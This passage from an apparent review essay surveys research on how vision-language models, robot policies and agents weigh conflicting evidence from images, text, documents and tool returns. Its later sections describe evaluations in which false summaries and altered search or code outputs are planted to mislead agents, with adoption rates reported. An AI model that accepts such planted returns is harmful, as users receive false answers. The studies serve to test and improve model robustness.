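The additive rule with fitted weights beat a rule that follows the surer source by 0.22 to 0.35, so the models were blending the two inputs. Adding an interaction, which would let a strong image change how much the passage counts, improved R squared by at most 0.001. The additive rule did about as well on three larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters. When the researchers damaged the inputs in new ways, by blacking out pixels and making the passages vaguer, the old weights predicted the answers almost as well as newly fitted ones.

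### How "blind faith in text" can arise

Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision-language models often follow a passage that contradicts the image, and called this "blind faith in text". But under the additive rule, a model can follow the text most of the time even if it gives the image more weight, as long as the text provides strong enough evidence. A passage usually states its answer outright, while a model has to interpret an image. With undamaged inputs, the average evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from the image.

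Qwen3.5-4B did this with photographs of real-world scenes. Its average text evidence was 4.8 in log-odds and its text weight was 0.48, so the text contributed about 2.3. The image evidence was 1.7 and the image weight was 0.71, so the image contributed 1.2. With scanned documents, the image evidence was much stronger, at 3.0, and the two contributions almost cancelled out, with the model leaning slightly towards the image.

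Observers can thus use the same rule but favour different sources, and a designer needs to know which part of the rule causes the difference. A sharper picture or a better image encoder would help if the image evidence is weak, but neither would fix an image weight that is too low.

Across the three types of image, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash had text weights of 0.43 to 0.60. Noise in the measurements can make fitted weights look too low, so Barua and colleagues also fitted them to averages over many items. The image weights then rose to about 1, but the text weights were still only 0.55 to 0.74. Both models seem to give the image roughly full weight and discount the passage when they have both.

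The log-odds measure which way a model leans, but its written answer may differ. The researchers turned some items into multiple-choice questions and let the models reason before answering. In 20% to 25% of cases, a model changed its answer when the two options swapped letters. In the rest, its choice matched the log-odds 75% to 82% of the time. Neither format let the models answer that the text and the image disagree.

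### A marker on a line

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, used positions, which have midpoints, unlike colours and invoice numbers. This allowed them to measure weights much as Ernst and Banks had done with people. Six vision-language models estimated where a marker lay on a ruled line from 0 to 1. A picture showed the marker as a blob, which grew wider and noisier over six levels. A sentence gave the position as an exact value or as a range covering up to half the line. On the conflict trials, the positions given by the picture and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

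The researchers measured each model's errors when it had only the picture, then calculated the weight an ideal observer with the same errors would give the picture in each of the 36 combinations. They compared this with the weight the model gave it. A slope of 1 would mean that the model's weight changed as much as the ideal weight did, and a slope of 0 would mean that it did not change.

| Model | Slope if the range is a bell curve | Slope if all values in the range are equally likely |
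|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The second column is the fairer test. A sentence that puts the marker "between 0.4 and 0.6" doesn't favour the middle of that range. If the picture suggests 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the sentence adds little except that the marker can't be above 0.6, so the ideal estimate gives the picture a weight of 0.94. Treating the range as a bell curve with the same spread would pull the estimate further towards 0.5 and reduce the picture's weight to 0.79.

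All six models gave the picture more weight when its ideal weight was higher, but none adjusted enough. The models' average weights for the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, people's weights were close to the predicted ones.

An average weight can also hide what a model does on each trial. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model with an average picture weight of 0.3 may therefore copy the text on most trials and read the picture on the rest. Such a model loses the main benefit of having two sources, as people do when they adopt one adviser's estimate instead of averaging.

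Some of the mistakes went the other way, giving the picture too much weight. When the picture was clear and a sentence gave the exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave the picture a weight of 0.70. An agent can't correct for the mistakes by always trusting pictures more, because this model would then make its worst errors when the text is exact.

Without the ruler, the models read the picture much less accurately, and five of the six gave the picture a weight of 0.07 or less. The ideal observer would have given it between 0.02 and 0.20. Removing the instruction to combine the two sources had less effect. In the five models tested without that instruction, the slopes still ranged from 0.21 to 0.71.

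### Purple bananas

What a model has learned about an object can also conflict with a picture of it. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana made purple, and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or the same question about "the object". Only the first version names the object, which cues its usual colour.

The models gave the colour in the photograph for 64% to 79% of the clear images. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09 for these images, a relative reduction of 6% to 12%. As the researchers drained colour from the photograph, the relative reduction grew in five of the six models. After four of the six steps, it was 10% to 36%. A prior should have more influence when the evidence is weaker, so this change is in the right direction. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was the right size, because the ideal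 observer they built for this task failed an accuracy check.

### Sources that a robot never needed

Under the weighting rule, a source's influence depends only on its reliability. In a trained network, it can also depend on whether the network needed that source during training. Xie and Alanwar tested this with two robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one set of simulated tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction showed what to do. In another, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so a robot could work out the task from the scene alone.

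The researchers then gave the robot an instruction that belonged to a different task in the same scene. When only the instruction identified the task, the OpenVLA-OFT policy completed the new task in 97% of trials. When the arrangement had always identified the task during training, the policy almost always carried out the old task instead, even though the instruction named another object in plain view. It did just as well with gibberish as with a real instruction.

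A second policy, π0.5, also followed 97% of the instructions in the first set. In the second set, it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The instruction influenced the policy enough to disrupt the usual task, but often not enough for it to complete the instructed one.

In a further experiment, Xie and Alanwar tried to create the same dependence on the scene by painting a coloured square on every training image to identify the task. They expected the robot to ignore instructions that conflicted with the square, but it still followed 92% of them, compared with 93% for a robot trained without squares. They suggest that the network had already learned to use instructions in its earlier training, so it did not need to learn the squares.

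Ignoring a cue is a different problem from misjudging its reliability. If a robot ignores either the scene or the instruction, a developer who tests it only where the two agree will get nearly perfect scores and miss the problem. Testing it where the scene and the instruction conflict reveals the problem.

### Does adding mean fusing?

The additive rule resembles forced fusion. In Barua and colleagues' experiment, the passage's influence didn't depend on how strongly the image contradicted it, whereas in the causal inference model a source's influence decreases as the sources disagree more.

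But an observer that allows for separate causes would also follow an additive rule in this task. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the passage describes the sky in the photograph and a 20% chance that it describes some other sky. If it describes the sky in the photograph, it favours grey over blue by 99 to 1. If not, it is equally likely to mention either colour. Overall, the passage mentions grey with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892 if the sky in the photograph is grey, and 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108 if it is blue. The passage therefore favours grey by only about 8 to 1, and the observer still adds this evidence to the evidence from the photograph.

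The low text weights of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash could come from a doubt like this or from a fixed habit of discounting text. These explanations make slightly different predictions. With this doubt, even the clearest passage could never favour its answer by more than 9 to 1, so the text's influence would level off as the passage got clearer. A fixed habit would reduce the influence of strong and weak evidence by the same proportion. Barua and colleagues also fitted a random forest, which could have detected a levelling-off, but it raised R squared by at most 0.015. This is weak evidence against the doubt, and the experiment wasn't designed to test for it.

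A more basic limitation is that the question about the sky allows only two answers, grey and blue, which are not a measurable distance apart. To see a model stop fusing, an experimenter has to use quantities and vary the gap between them. Xie and Alanwar used quantities, but only two small gaps. Ma and colleagues always showed the same stimulus in both formats.

### A hidden cause that always exists

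Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied a task that sounds very close to causal inference. They trained 45 tiny transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. In each group, one symbol stood for a cause that was either plus or minus, and the other two stood for its effects. Each effect had the same sign as the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which set of symbols the group used.

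Working out the cause from its effects helped the networks predict the next symbol, as they had to do. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one plus makes it 80% likely that the cause is plus, and two make it 94% likely. A plus and a minus cancel out, leaving 50%. For one set of symbols, the researchers never trained the networks to predict the cause from both effects. The networks still made reasonable predictions for those symbols, though less accurate than on familiar cases, which suggests they had learned a general way to combine evidence.

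A direction in the networks' internal activity also tracked the evidence about the cause, and changing it altered the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Another part of the calculation tracked how many symbols the network had already received. A network can therefore distinguish having no evidence from having two pieces that cancel out, even though the probability of the cause is 50% in both cases. An agent would need to make the same distinction to flag a conflict.

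However, the two effects in this task always have a common cause, so when they disagree, one of them must have failed to match that cause. The experiment shows that small transformers can infer the value of a shared cause, but it doesn't test whether they can infer that two effects share one.

### Networks that do separate cues

Other artificial networks solve the full problem. Tong and colleagues built one by hand to locate a flash and a sound. The starting activity of the units that receive both signals represented the prior probability that the flash and sound had a common cause. At priors of 5%, 50% and 95%, the network's average estimates stayed close to those of the causal inference model as the gap between the flash and sound changed. The designers supplied the prior and most of the method.

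A network can also learn to separate cues. In *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, Rideaux and colleagues trained one on signals from vision and the vestibular system, which senses movement and balance. Monkeys have some brain cells that respond best when the two senses report movement in the same direction, and others that respond best when the directions are opposite. Scientists hadn't known what the second kind was for. According to Ghosh and Butler, the trained network developed both kinds of unit, and switching units off showed that both contributed to causal inference, which would make sense if the network has to compare the evidence for one cause with the evidence for two. Ghosh and Butler also describe a 2013 network by Yamashita and colleagues, in which units for nearby positions excite each other and units for distant positions inhibit each other. The network fuses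 or separates signals appropriately without having to learn those connections.

*Setting up for failure* trained a network to locate a sound that came with a light, using the noise levels and the 28% prior that Körding and colleagues had found in people. When the sound and light were close together, the network's answers formed a single cluster. As the gap grew, they formed two clusters, one for a common cause and one for separate causes, with about the right number of answers in each. But the training answers came from an ideal observer that already used the causal inference model, so the network learned to imitate causal inference and didn't have to discover it.

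The way a network is trained can also prevent it from separating cues. In a memory task in the same paper, the training answers imitated those of people, who sometimes recall the wrong item's colour, so the answers clustered around two colours. The researchers trained one network to minimise squared error, a common training objective, and it gave colours between the two. An agent trained this way on thermometer readings of 4 and 10 might report about 7 degrees at B, an unlikely temperature.

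These networks are all small and specialised. They show that a network can separate cues if its designers train or build it to. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, so it may or may not have developed the same ability.

### Following the picture instead of the sound

Some larger audio-visual models seem to do the opposite of what they should under the causal inference model. *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (2025) tested how well people and AI models locate a sound when the picture is misleading or missing. In its opening example, someone hears a bark and turns towards it but finds only a parked car, while a silent dog sits nearby. People mostly relied on the sound, while the models often picked the misleading object in the picture and in many cases did no better than chance.

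An observer that had inferred separate causes would have ignored the picture and located the sound by ear. The models may have failed to detect the conflict, or they may make little use of a sound's direction in general. If the source of a sound is usually visible in the training data, a model can do well by finding a likely object, much as OpenVLA-OFT could ignore instructions when the scene gave enough information. The weakness isn't inevitable, because a model the researchers trained themselves did better than existing ones with fewer training examples.

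### The missing test

A direct test would give a model two cues to position, vary the distance between the cued positions over a wide range, and ask whether there is one object or two and where each one is. No published experiment appears to have tested a language model or a vision-language model this way. Ghosh and Butler's review covers trained networks that perform causal inference but includes no such test of these models.

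Xie and Alanwar's ruled line would be a good starting point. Suppose the picture and the sentence are equally noisy, the marker can be anywhere on the line, and the cues share a cause half the time. The table shows the probability of a common cause for different gaps between the cues, away from the ends of the line.

| Gap | Both standard deviations 0.03 | Both standard deviations 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
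| 0.05 | 82% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 37% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 0.01% | 23% |
| 0.30 | Almost zero | 1% |

The two gaps in the original experiment cover only the top half of the table. With noisier cues, even a model that infers causes perfectly would mostly fuse at both gaps. The candidates behave very differently at gaps of 0.20 and 0.30. If a model always fuses, the sentence will pull its estimate of the marker in the picture by the same fraction of the gap at every gap size. If it uses a fixed cut-off, the pull will stop at the same gap however noisy the cues are. If it infers causes, the pull will continue to larger gaps when the cues are noisier.

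The experimenter would also have to tell the model that the sentence might describe a different marker. Otherwise the question implies there is only one marker, and fusing the cues however far apart they are could be a sensible response. Varying how often the cues refer to the same marker would show whether the model adjusts its prior.

The question "one or two?" should come in a separate conversation because, as in the experiment by Lee, Kum and colleagues, a direct question could draw the model's attention to a conflict. A model might answer "two" when asked and still fuse the cues when it estimates a position. An agent that behaved this way could flag a conflict if its designer made it check, and would need the check because its estimates alone would not reveal the conflict.

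### Adding the step from outside

A designer can also put a separate program around existing models to decide whether to fuse their predictions. *Mind the Divergence* (2026) describes a system that recognises a speaker's emotions from words, voice and face. The system measures how much the three predictions differ and treats a large difference as a sign that they may not reflect the same emotion. It gives most of the weight to the most reliable source when the predictions agree, and spreads the weight more evenly when they conflict.

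Using the gap this way is almost the opposite of keeping sources separate. Someone may say "I'm fine" in a shaking voice because they are being polite while their voice shows how they feel. Weighting the words and voice more evenly would produce a milder emotion that neither supports, just as the random-effects average gave 6.8 degrees for readings of 4 and 10. Spreading the weight keeps the system from relying too much on one bad source, but it still produces a single answer.

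The system in *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* explicitly calculates the probability of a common cause. One existing model estimates what a sound is and where it comes from, and another finds objects in the camera image. The system first discards objects that couldn't make that kind of sound. It then compares the sound's direction with those of the remaining objects, and averages over the possibilities that each of them, or something out of view, made the sound. Neither model needs retraining.

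This reduced the average error slightly, while always fusing doubled it. Given one sound from a visible source and one from outside the picture, the program assigned the higher probability of a common cause to the visible one 92% of the time. The researchers had no direct record of which sounds and objects shared a cause, so they used human labels of whether the source was in view. But the detector can miss a source that is in view, which leaves the sound with no matching object.

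The same paper compares the program with a network that learned to use sound and vision together. The table shows average errors in degrees on a stereo-sound version of the test.

| System | Source in view | Source out of view | All sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 16.6 | 25.7 | 24.6 |
| Network trained on both | 19.1 | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Separate common-cause step | 13.8 | 26.0 | 24.2 |

The jointly trained network was the most accurate on average across all sounds, but that average hides the fact that it did worse than the sound-only system when the source was in view. Vision should have helped most for those sources, and it did in the system with the separate common-cause step.

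The explicit common-cause step was sometimes too cautious. In the main test, which used four microphones, always fusing reduced the error for visible sources by 15 degrees, but the common-cause step reduced it by less than 3, possibly because the program assumed a typical hearing error of 14.7 degrees, while the errors for visible sources averaged 28. It would then have treated many large hearing errors as sounds from somewhere other than the visible source.

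The program also relies on a manually written list of which objects can make which sounds. If the list has no entry for an object, or the camera model fails to detect it, the program uses the sound alone. An equivalent list for an agent that compares documents would have to specify which names refer to the same company and which definitions of unemployment are the same, and would be much harder to write.

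## What do current models do with documents that contradict each other?

The right way to handle contradictory documents depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan et al.) sorts disagreements among search results by type, specifies how a model should respond to each, and tests how often models do so.

### A response for each kind of conflict

| Kind | Example | Response called for |
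|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page says the Titanic sailed on 10 April 1912, another says April 1912 | Answer directly, without raising doubts |
| Complementary information | The biggest airport is King Fahd by land area and Atlanta by passengers | Give both answers, but not as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Pages disagree about whether fasting is good for people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
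| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful |
| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a television series | Ignore the wrong page |

So an agent should fuse the pages about the Titanic, keep the two airports separate, flag the medical disagreement, and choose one source in the last two cases. This rule is practical, but it lets an agent silently drop a page it believes is wrong. In the television example, the series began on 4 April 2017, and the wrong page gave the date of the last episode, 30 May. Explaining the mix-up would help a reader who had seen the other date.

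Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, with about nine search results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled each question, then discussed their differences. A third reviewed the result. The annotators found no conflict for 161 questions and conflicting opinions for 115.

With an ordinary prompt, models responded appropriately to 59% to 68% of the questions, according to an automated judge that matched human judgements 89% of the time. When a question had a single right answer, they included it about nine times in ten. Their main weakness was how they presented disagreements between documents.

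Telling the models the correct kind of conflict raised the rate to between 88% and 91%. In practice, an agent has to identify the kind itself, and the models did so correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. When they had to name the kind before answering, they improved by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 24 when they were told the kind. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on.

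| Kind of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model names the kind first | Model is told the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36% | 73% | 88% |

Nearly all of the improvement from naming the kind of conflict was in cases of conflicting opinions. In a sample of 40 failures, the model often gave only one side of a real debate, or strongly favoured it. When the sources agreed or some were just out of date, it often hedged or listed several possible answers. It flagged too little in some cases and too much in others, so a general instruction to be more cautious could make the second problem worse.

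### Several kinds of conflict at once

A single search can return more than one kind of conflict, but earlier datasets mostly dealt with one at a time. AmbigDocs (2024), for example, consists of questions about different people or things with the same name, so an agent only has to keep the answers separate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, which builds on AmbigDocs by adding false and irrelevant documents.

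Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor, and a third gives 1998 for the basketball player. An agent should report the first two dates, say which man each refers to, and reject the third.

RAMDocs has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. With all the documents in a single prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed 33% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 25% and Qwen2.5 72B 21%. The strict scoring partly explains these low figures. If a question has two valid answers and one false one, a model with an independent 70% chance of handling each correctly will pass 34% of the time.

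Wang and colleagues also tested a debate method, MADAM-RAG. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The other copies then receive this summary and can defend or change their answers. The debate runs for up to three rounds. In the example, the copies with the 1963 and 1956 documents can both keep their answers once it is clear that the documents describe different men.

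The debate raised pass rates on RAMDocs by 2 to 6 points. The gains were at least twice as large on datasets with only one kind of conflict, so sorting valid answers from false ones within the same set of documents seems to be harder.

The number of documents supporting an answer also affected the results, even when it shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues took questions with two valid answers and increased the support for one of them from one document to three. With a single prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by up to 8 points because it more often left out the answer with less support. The debate method reduced this problem, since the copy of the model that had the lone document could still argue for its answer. Adding as many as three false documents lowered the single-prompt score far more, by 46%, and also lowered the debate method's score.

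### Measuring the conflicts that an answer leaves out

An answer can be faithful to one document and still hide the fact that another contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure this. A language model breaks an answer into separate claims, then checks each claim against every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. This gives two scores, for which lower is better:

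count score = claims in conflict / all claims

ratio score = average over claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

For example, suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two describe exceptions, such as severe allergies. The claim "everyone should get vaccinated" has two documents on each side, so its ratio is 0.5. If the answer recommends vaccination for most people and mentions the exceptions, all four documents support at least part of the claim, which counts as support, so the ratio is zero.

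In the labelling step, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90% of the conflicts in 2,293 test items and wrongly reported a conflict in 2% of the items without one. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the original datasets' labels.

They then had three models write short reports on 100 contested topics, using documents that contradicted each other. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

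| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt to hedge and consider all views | Detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

The prompts made almost no difference, perhaps partly because of how the score works. For example, a report might say that one trial found a drug effective and a later trial did not. If the model that splits the report into claims extracts "the drug is effective" and "the drug is not effective", these count as a conflict even though the report clearly described the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed attribution may have raised the scores in this way. The figures of about 50% therefore probably overstate how often the models resolved conflicts silently.

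The scores were more useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues gave four models two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, along with ten search results per question. Each model answered, received a report of any conflicts between its answer and the documents, and answered again.

| Model | Search results only | With a prompt to use the evidence carefully | After conflict feedback |
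|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Where the check found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its 171 right answers wrong. Some of the gain over the careful prompt may come from having a second attempt.

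One of the spoiled answers shows a risk of feedback that ignores how reliable the documents are. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model that the paper doesn't name first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too. Asking gpt-oss-20b to rate each document's trustworthiness before revising its answers raised its accuracy by only 0.16 points, or about one question.

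### Contradictory medical pages

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 920 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair gave opposite answers to one of 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Experts had used scientific evidence to decide the correct answers. The models had to answer yes or no, and the table shows how often four of the models were right.

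| Model | No pages | Correct page only | Wrong page only | Both, correct page first | Both, wrong page first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The models were instructed to answer from the pages, so a model that followed a single wrong page was partly obeying instructions. The trials with both pages are a better test of judgement. GPT-4o did better with two contradictory pages than with none, which suggests it could often identify the correct page. But its accuracy fell by 13 points when the wrong page came first, even though page order has no bearing on reliability. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with both pages than without any. It would have done better by always answering no, which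 was correct for 73.5% of the pairs.

Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in its answers stayed near certainty in every condition, much as a forced-fusion estimate keeps the same standard deviation however far apart the sources are. Confidence fell when the pages contradicted each other in Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training. An agent could flag a conflict when its confidence drops in this way.

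The models couldn't answer that the pages disagreed. Schuster and colleagues did include the option "Can't be answered" in one of their experiments, which used two equally plausible tables that contradicted each other about a fictional person, place or thing. The models had no information about the sources, so they had no good reason to prefer either table. Yet only one of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" an average probability above 50%, and seven gave it less than 3%.

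### Reliability or surface features?

Models can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones to some extent, but their answers often reflect this only slightly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a real news site had given a figure, which was often wrong, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity.

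The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in only 51% to 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The size of the change correlated weakly with the site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03).

Newer and larger models were better at judging claims. GPT-5 kept an initially correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. This might not matter when a model can check a claim against its own knowledge, but people often use search to find facts that the model doesn't know.

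Asking the models to rate each site first helped somewhat. Their ratings correlated with published reliability scores at 0.41, and the changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. Because both steps were imperfect, the changes still correlated with the published scores at only 0.09. Telling the models to weight new evidence by its reliability also made them pay more attention to the source, but they abandoned correct answers more often.

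Schuster and colleagues give a clearer example of a surface feature outweighing the source, in which repeating a claim reversed the models' preference. When a social media account's table appeared twice against one table from a government agency, the average preference shifted by 30 percentage points and every model favoured the account. When one table instead named two accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of sources.

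Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repetition, which reduced the effect by up to 79% when combined with a prompt about credibility. But the training wouldn't fix original preferences that were wrong.

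*From Evidence to Judgment* has a model judge a page's quality partly from its web address before it identifies the kind of conflict. Government sites, peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets rank high, while blogs and social media rank low. But a government page can be out of date, and a blog can link to the original data.

### When the agent does its own research

An agent that does its own searching also has to decide when it has read enough. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks. In one, the agent has to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No page states the answer, but the agent can work it out from either of two sets of records. The experimenters then add one false summary that names a different supplier.

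| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record on every task, but it stopped searching sooner when the false summary was available, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. When the experimenters gave it all the records along with the false summary, it answered correctly on 91 tasks. Most errors therefore seem to come from stopping too early, although the agent sometimes found proof that the summary was wrong and still followed it.

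The summary's apparent source made some difference. Of the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved without the false summary, it adopted the false answer on 84% when the summary was presented as a trade review, 83% when it was presented as an official audit report, and 54% when it was presented as a hedged post on an anonymous forum. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 tasks in the run used for comparison. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67, but the people who wrote those instructions already knew what kind of trap to expect.

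Commercial research tools often give one-sided answers to disputed questions, even though such questions often have no single answer. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to several products in August 2025 and counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked either points for or points against. The rate was 55% for GPT-5's deep-research mode, 63% for both Perplexity's and YouChat's, 80% for Gemini's and 95% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode.

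Some of the questions favoured one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which naturally invites a list of reasons. But GPT-5 gave opposite one-sided answers when the same debate was phrased to favour each side, so two people could come away with opposite impressions of the same evidence.

Later studies had mixed results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini took a stance on 5.6% of debate queries, less often than the AI summaries in Google's search results. This doesn't contradict the *DeepTRACE* results, because an answer can avoid taking a stance and still leave out one side's arguments. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that summaries from Perplexity and Google covered negative sources less than other sources, by about 10 percentage points for Perplexity. In a small test in *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5 reached the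 correct verdict on all ten claims, including three with conflicting evidence or mixed verdicts from fact-checkers.

### Does it help readers to see the conflict?

Readers are unlikely to notice a conflict between sources if the answer doesn't mention it. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results. It also cites a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the citations were wrong. A list of sources can therefore reassure readers without revealing that the sources disagree.

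Seeing a disagreement seems to make people more careful. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. When the summaries and reviews conflicted, participants' odds of finding the information sufficient were about half what they were when the two agreed. Participants tended to trust the reviews more, partly because they found an AI's expertise harder to verify.

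Participants also wanted to see the distribution of ratings, which would show whether the disagreement came from a few unhappy customers or from half of the reviewers. A sentence such as "opinions are mixed" doesn't show this. However, wanting more information doesn't mean that participants would make better decisions with it.

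## What do current agents do when a tool return conflicts with other evidence?

An agent often has some idea of the answer before it calls a tool. It may remember who leads a country before it searches the web, or be able to do a sum that it passes to a calculator. The tool's output, called its return, can contradict that idea, the user's instructions or another tool's return.

### How often tools and memory disagree

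Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked models each question twice, once telling them to use only their own knowledge and once only tools, and counted a tool-memory conflict when the two answers differed. Across seven older models, the rate ranged from 14% of questions for GPT-4o to 83% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and other technical subjects. Some of them may have nothing to do with tools, since a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

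The table shows who was right, as a percentage of all questions.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, only the tool-based answer right | 7.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Conflict, only the answer from memory right | 2.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 33.4 |
| Conflict, both wrong | 4.2 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 36.4 |
| Agreement, both wrong | 9.4 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 3.4 |

Always trusting the tool would have given the right answer in about half of GPT-4o's conflicts between memory and tools, but in only 7% of QwQ's. The errors may not come from the tools, because a model can also choose the wrong tool, pass it the wrong input or misread the result. On 9.4% of questions, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer from memory and with tools, so comparing the two answers cannot reveal those errors.

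Cheng and colleagues tried warning the models about misinformation, rewording questions to ask about opinions, and retrieving extra documents. None of these resolved the conflicts effectively.

### What happens when the tool is wrong

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false returns from three tools. In the web-search task, agents answered 418 factual questions while software rewrote the search results to support a false answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In other runs, the results named an invented person, "Teslan Fengrave", or gave "11", the answer to an unrelated question.

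In another task, agents asked a second language model, called a sub-agent, to summarise papers and novels. The researchers replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one, or added a false claim. In the last task, agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

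The adoption rate is how often an agent carried the false return into its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool.

| False return | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: false claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
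| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code: wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Plausibility clearly affected the models' answers to some extent, since they accepted "11" much less often than "Olaf Scholz". Adopting a search result is sometimes reasonable, because people use search partly to find out what has changed. But the override rate for plausible answers was above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II when given the altered results.

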